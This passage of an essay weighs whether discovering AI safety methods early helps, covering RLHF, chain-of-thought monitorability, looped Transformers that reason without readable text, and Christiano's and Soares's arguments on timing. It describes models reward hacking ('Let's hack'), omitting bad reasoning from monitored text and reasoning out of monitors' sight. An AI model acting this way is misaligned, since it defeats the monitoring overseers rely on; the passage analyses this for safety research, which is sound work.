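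AI methods are also harder to hold back than hardware. In Sandberg's survey of past bans, restrictions tended to work when a technology needed large, visible infrastructure or when few people wanted it, and to fail when people had strong reasons to develop it and could do so cheaply and out of sight. Chip plants fit the first description and most AI methods fit the second. A safety researcher who keeps a useful method secret therefore probably delays it only until somebody else finds it.

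But a head start on a protective method can wash out too. If powerful AI arrives in month 60 and others would have found the method in month 36, finding it in month 24 doesn't affect whether it exists in month 60. The early discovery makes the world safer only if people do something useful with the extra 12 months. If the finder would otherwise have found a different protective method, that one now comes later, so the swap helps only if having the first method a year earlier does more good than delaying the second does harm.

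### What people can do with an extra year

The simplest use of the extra year is to study the method. In the example, researchers would have 36 months instead of 24 to learn how it fails and test repairs. But the time counts only once models are good enough to run the method. If models reach that point in month 40, researchers have 20 months either way. Christiano's plans for debate ran into this problem because debate needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

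An early method can also make other safety work possible, which is Christiano's main argument for RLHF. Debate and similar proposals build directly on RLHF. He also argued that warnings about how RLHF might fail would persuade few people before anyone had built it. Once it existed, researchers could train a model against evaluators too weak to judge it and see whether the model learned to mislead them.

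Critics worried that RLHF would cover up problems by producing models whose behavior looks good even where it isn't. Christiano answered that researchers could still train models without it for comparison, and that companies would otherwise have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes. This is a fair reply, but the second point also limits how much RLHF helped safety research. If companies would have done something similar anyway, safety researchers would have had something similar to study, only later. The benefit is how much sooner the next step came, and by Christiano's account much of the follow-up work had to wait for better models.

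### Readable and hidden reasoning

An early method can also change which designs become standard. The clearest current example is whether AI systems reason in text that people can read.

An ordinary Transformer passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. If a problem takes more sequential steps than the network has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in. For example, if a network has 100 layers and each layer does one step, a 1,000-step problem takes ten passes, so the model has to write at least nine tokens before its answer.

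In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations describe a model's written reasoning as working memory. They argue that on hard enough tasks models have to write out some of their reasoning, and that people can usually understand it because models learn from human writing. A second program can then read the reasoning and flag signs of bad intent, such as "Let's hack," which models have written when exploiting flaws in their training.

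Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. A model might leave its worst reasoning out of the text, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Heavier reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary English, and rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make the text a less accurate record of its reasoning. New designs might let models reason without writing any of it down.

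According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI has already used a design of this last kind, a "looped Transformer", for part of GPT-6 Astra. In such a design, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model writes anything. If the 100-layer network could do all 1,000 steps this way, it could write its answer straight away.

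Kahn cites studies in which looped designs matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, a factor of 2 to 10. If that saving applied to training, it would be worth roughly three to eleven months of progress in the earlier example, where effective compute grows 12× a year. A company whose rivals were using loops would find it hard to give them up.

Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Sandberg lists ways an early technology shapes later ones, including attracting investment, setting a standard and influencing public attitudes and regulation. Readable reasoning came first, so companies built monitors around it and some people came to regard it as a norm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the first press report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few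 red lines. If looped models had come before readable ones, the industry might not have had that red line.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, replied that OpenAI had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on architecture. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it.

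The order of discoveries matters much less here if Pachocki is right, because the loss would come with better models whichever designs people found first. A later OpenAI study that he helped supervise, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), partly supports him. It found that models reason better without writing anything down when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also improved this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

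Scale and design both seem to matter, but the study's summary doesn't give the relative sizes of their effects. The study also relies on two indirect measures that the researchers call imperfect. Because more pretraining compute mainly improves prediction, part of the loss would follow the hardware schedule. The part caused by architecture depends on which designs companies choose, and a company that adopts such a design early brings that part of the loss forward.

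People may also be able to undo some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This training improved monitoring in all three models tested, which researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The result is evidence against permanent lock-in, but it comes only from test models, and the method works on reasoning that a model writes down. How the method would help with reasoning that stays inside a loop is less clear.

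Pachocki now wants companies to agree on part of the order of discoveries. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that in November he proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they reach a set milestone in monitoring AI behavior. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He didn't say where the first limit should be. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the idea a week later and cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common rules.

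If companies kept to such a limit, the date of the next milestone would depend on monitoring rather than hardware. Someone who found a better monitoring method a year early might then bring more powerful models forward by as much as a year. The method would still have come before the models, as its inventor wanted, but she could no longer say that her work had not affected the pace.

### A year now against half a year later

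Christiano estimates that faster progress that takes a year from the world now later gives back half a year. If time later is worth twice as much for safety as time now, the two effects cancel.

Let *c* be the share of the lost year that is later recovered, and *v* the value of a later year relative to a present one. The net effect, in present years, is *cv* − 1.

| Share regained | Later year worth the same | Worth 2× | Worth 4× | Worth 10× |
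|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A quarter | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Half | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| All | 0 | +1 | +3 | +9 |

The bottom row represents the strong form of the wash-out argument, in which powerful AI arrives on its original date. The whole year then moves from the early period to the late one, which is a good trade whenever late time is worth more than early time. The top row applies when the dangerous system arrives before the head start has ended, leaving no later period in which to recover any of the lost time.

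Christiano thought late time was worth much more than early time, partly because investment in safety grows as the danger becomes obvious. He guessed that work done closer to a catastrophe was at least ten times as valuable as most of what the safety community was doing at the time, though he put the average ratio lower. At a ratio of ten, regaining a tenth of the lost year would be enough to break even.

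Even so, he thought faster progress had probably switched from helpful to harmful around GPT-3 and was probably harmful on balance by 2023, though less harmful than people who ignored the regained time would guess. He also said he might later change his mind if it turned out that good safety work had only begun once researchers had risky systems to study.

### Work that needs uninterrupted years

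Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that one cannot add up safety work in this way. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that making powerful AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces of serial work, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it.

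If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just time to finish the safety research that takes 25 years of sequential work. If somebody brings AI forward by two years, that research remains unfinished, even if the work that does so also completes all 900 person-years of parallel research. A researcher who says her work advances safety twice as much as capability may be gaining parallel research time, which is plentiful, by losing sequential time, which is scarce. Soares thinks observing the behavior of current models is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential, like Einstein's work on general relativity.

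Christiano's sum can therefore break even while the outcome gets worse. Each trade of a year now for half a year later makes powerful AI arrive half a year sooner. In Soares's example, two such trades leave exactly 25 years, and a third leaves 24.5.

But the objection assumes that an early idea makes powerful AI arrive sooner. If compute fixes the arrival date, an early idea takes no time away from research that must be done in sequence, and it may even add some. Suppose a piece of safety research takes five years and can't start until models reason in readable text. If powerful AI is due in month 84, discovering how to build such models in month 24 leaves exactly enough time, while discovering it in month 36 leaves the research a year short. A commenter on Soares's post similarly argued that some research on interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, may have to be done in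 sequence and needs networks worth studying.

In the weak form of the wash-out argument, an early idea brings powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Nobody knows how long the sequential safety work will take, so losing those days slightly lowers the chance of finishing it in time. If the work is equally likely to finish at any point in a 30-year range around the arrival date, losing a year lowers that chance by about 3.3 percentage points, and losing three days lowers it by about 0.03 points. The effect is tiny for one researcher but adds up if many people make the same choice.

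He also disputes how much time there will be near the end. He expects rival discoveries, leaks, poor security and enthusiasm to lead companies that are close to powerful AI to build it quickly. If so, the half year that Christiano expects to get back may be worth little.

Other commenters questioned how much of the work is sequential. Engineering tends to speed up when more people join, as it has in wartime. One commenter thought practical safety methods that work well enough for current systems might be sufficient if those systems then helped make the next ones safe. Another answered that engineers can work in parallel only once somebody has worked out what the problem is, and that nobody has yet done this for AI safety. On that view, this first step is sequential, and more people can't speed it up.

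### Judging one's own research

All these arguments require a researcher to estimate the value of her own work, often before any benefit has appeared. Sandberg reports that someone asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, and Maxim answered that it would make war impossible.

A commenter on Soares's post observed that most of the ways a method might help safety haven't happened yet, so a motivated person can reach either conclusion and will tend to reach the flattering one. Conjecture similarly argued that, because advances in capability bring money and prestige, people should meet a much higher standard of evidence before justifying them as safety work. Rohin Shah replied that these incentives didn't match his experience at DeepMind or at his previous research group, and that few people were arguing for safety researchers to advance capabilities.

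Even unbiased researchers would publish too much if each decided alone. Suppose 20 researchers independently have the same idea, which is harmful on balance, and each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse and recommends pooling judgments. Protective projects benefit from the same effect, because only one funder has to see their value.

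Refusing to publish or work on anything that might spill over also has a downside. One participant in the discussion of Conjecture's essay first guessed that the harm from spillovers equals 1 to 10 percent of the value of safety research. He then lowered this to about 1 percent, because compute, products and the training of new people also drive AI progress. He added that avoiding 30 percent of safety topics would do two to four times as much damage as doing 30 percent less work. These are guesses by someone defending the research, so they need the same skepticism, but they are at least specific enough for others to check.

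### What evidence would decide the question

The value of late time depends on whether lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. Researchers could test how many safety findings about 2023 models still hold for 2026 models. If most do, early study was worth nearly as much as late study, and Christiano's *v* is close to one. If few do, *v* is high, but that result would also count against an early method whose main benefit was extra years of studying weak models.

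To evaluate Soares's argument, it would help to know how much adding researchers speeds up safety research. Suppose five researchers took four years to answer a question. If 20 researchers could have answered it in about one year, the work is parallel, but if they would still have needed nearly four, it is limited by calendar time. This is harder to test for the theoretical work he cares about most, because few people do it and there is no agreed standard for when a question has been answered.

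The question about readable reasoning is the easiest to settle by experiment. A laboratory could train a looped model and an ordinary one until they predict text equally well, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare how often a monitor catches each misbehaving. If both were about equally hard to monitor, early use of loops would have changed little. If the looped model were much harder to monitor, the laboratory could try Bakker and Anwar's training on it and see how much of the difference remained.
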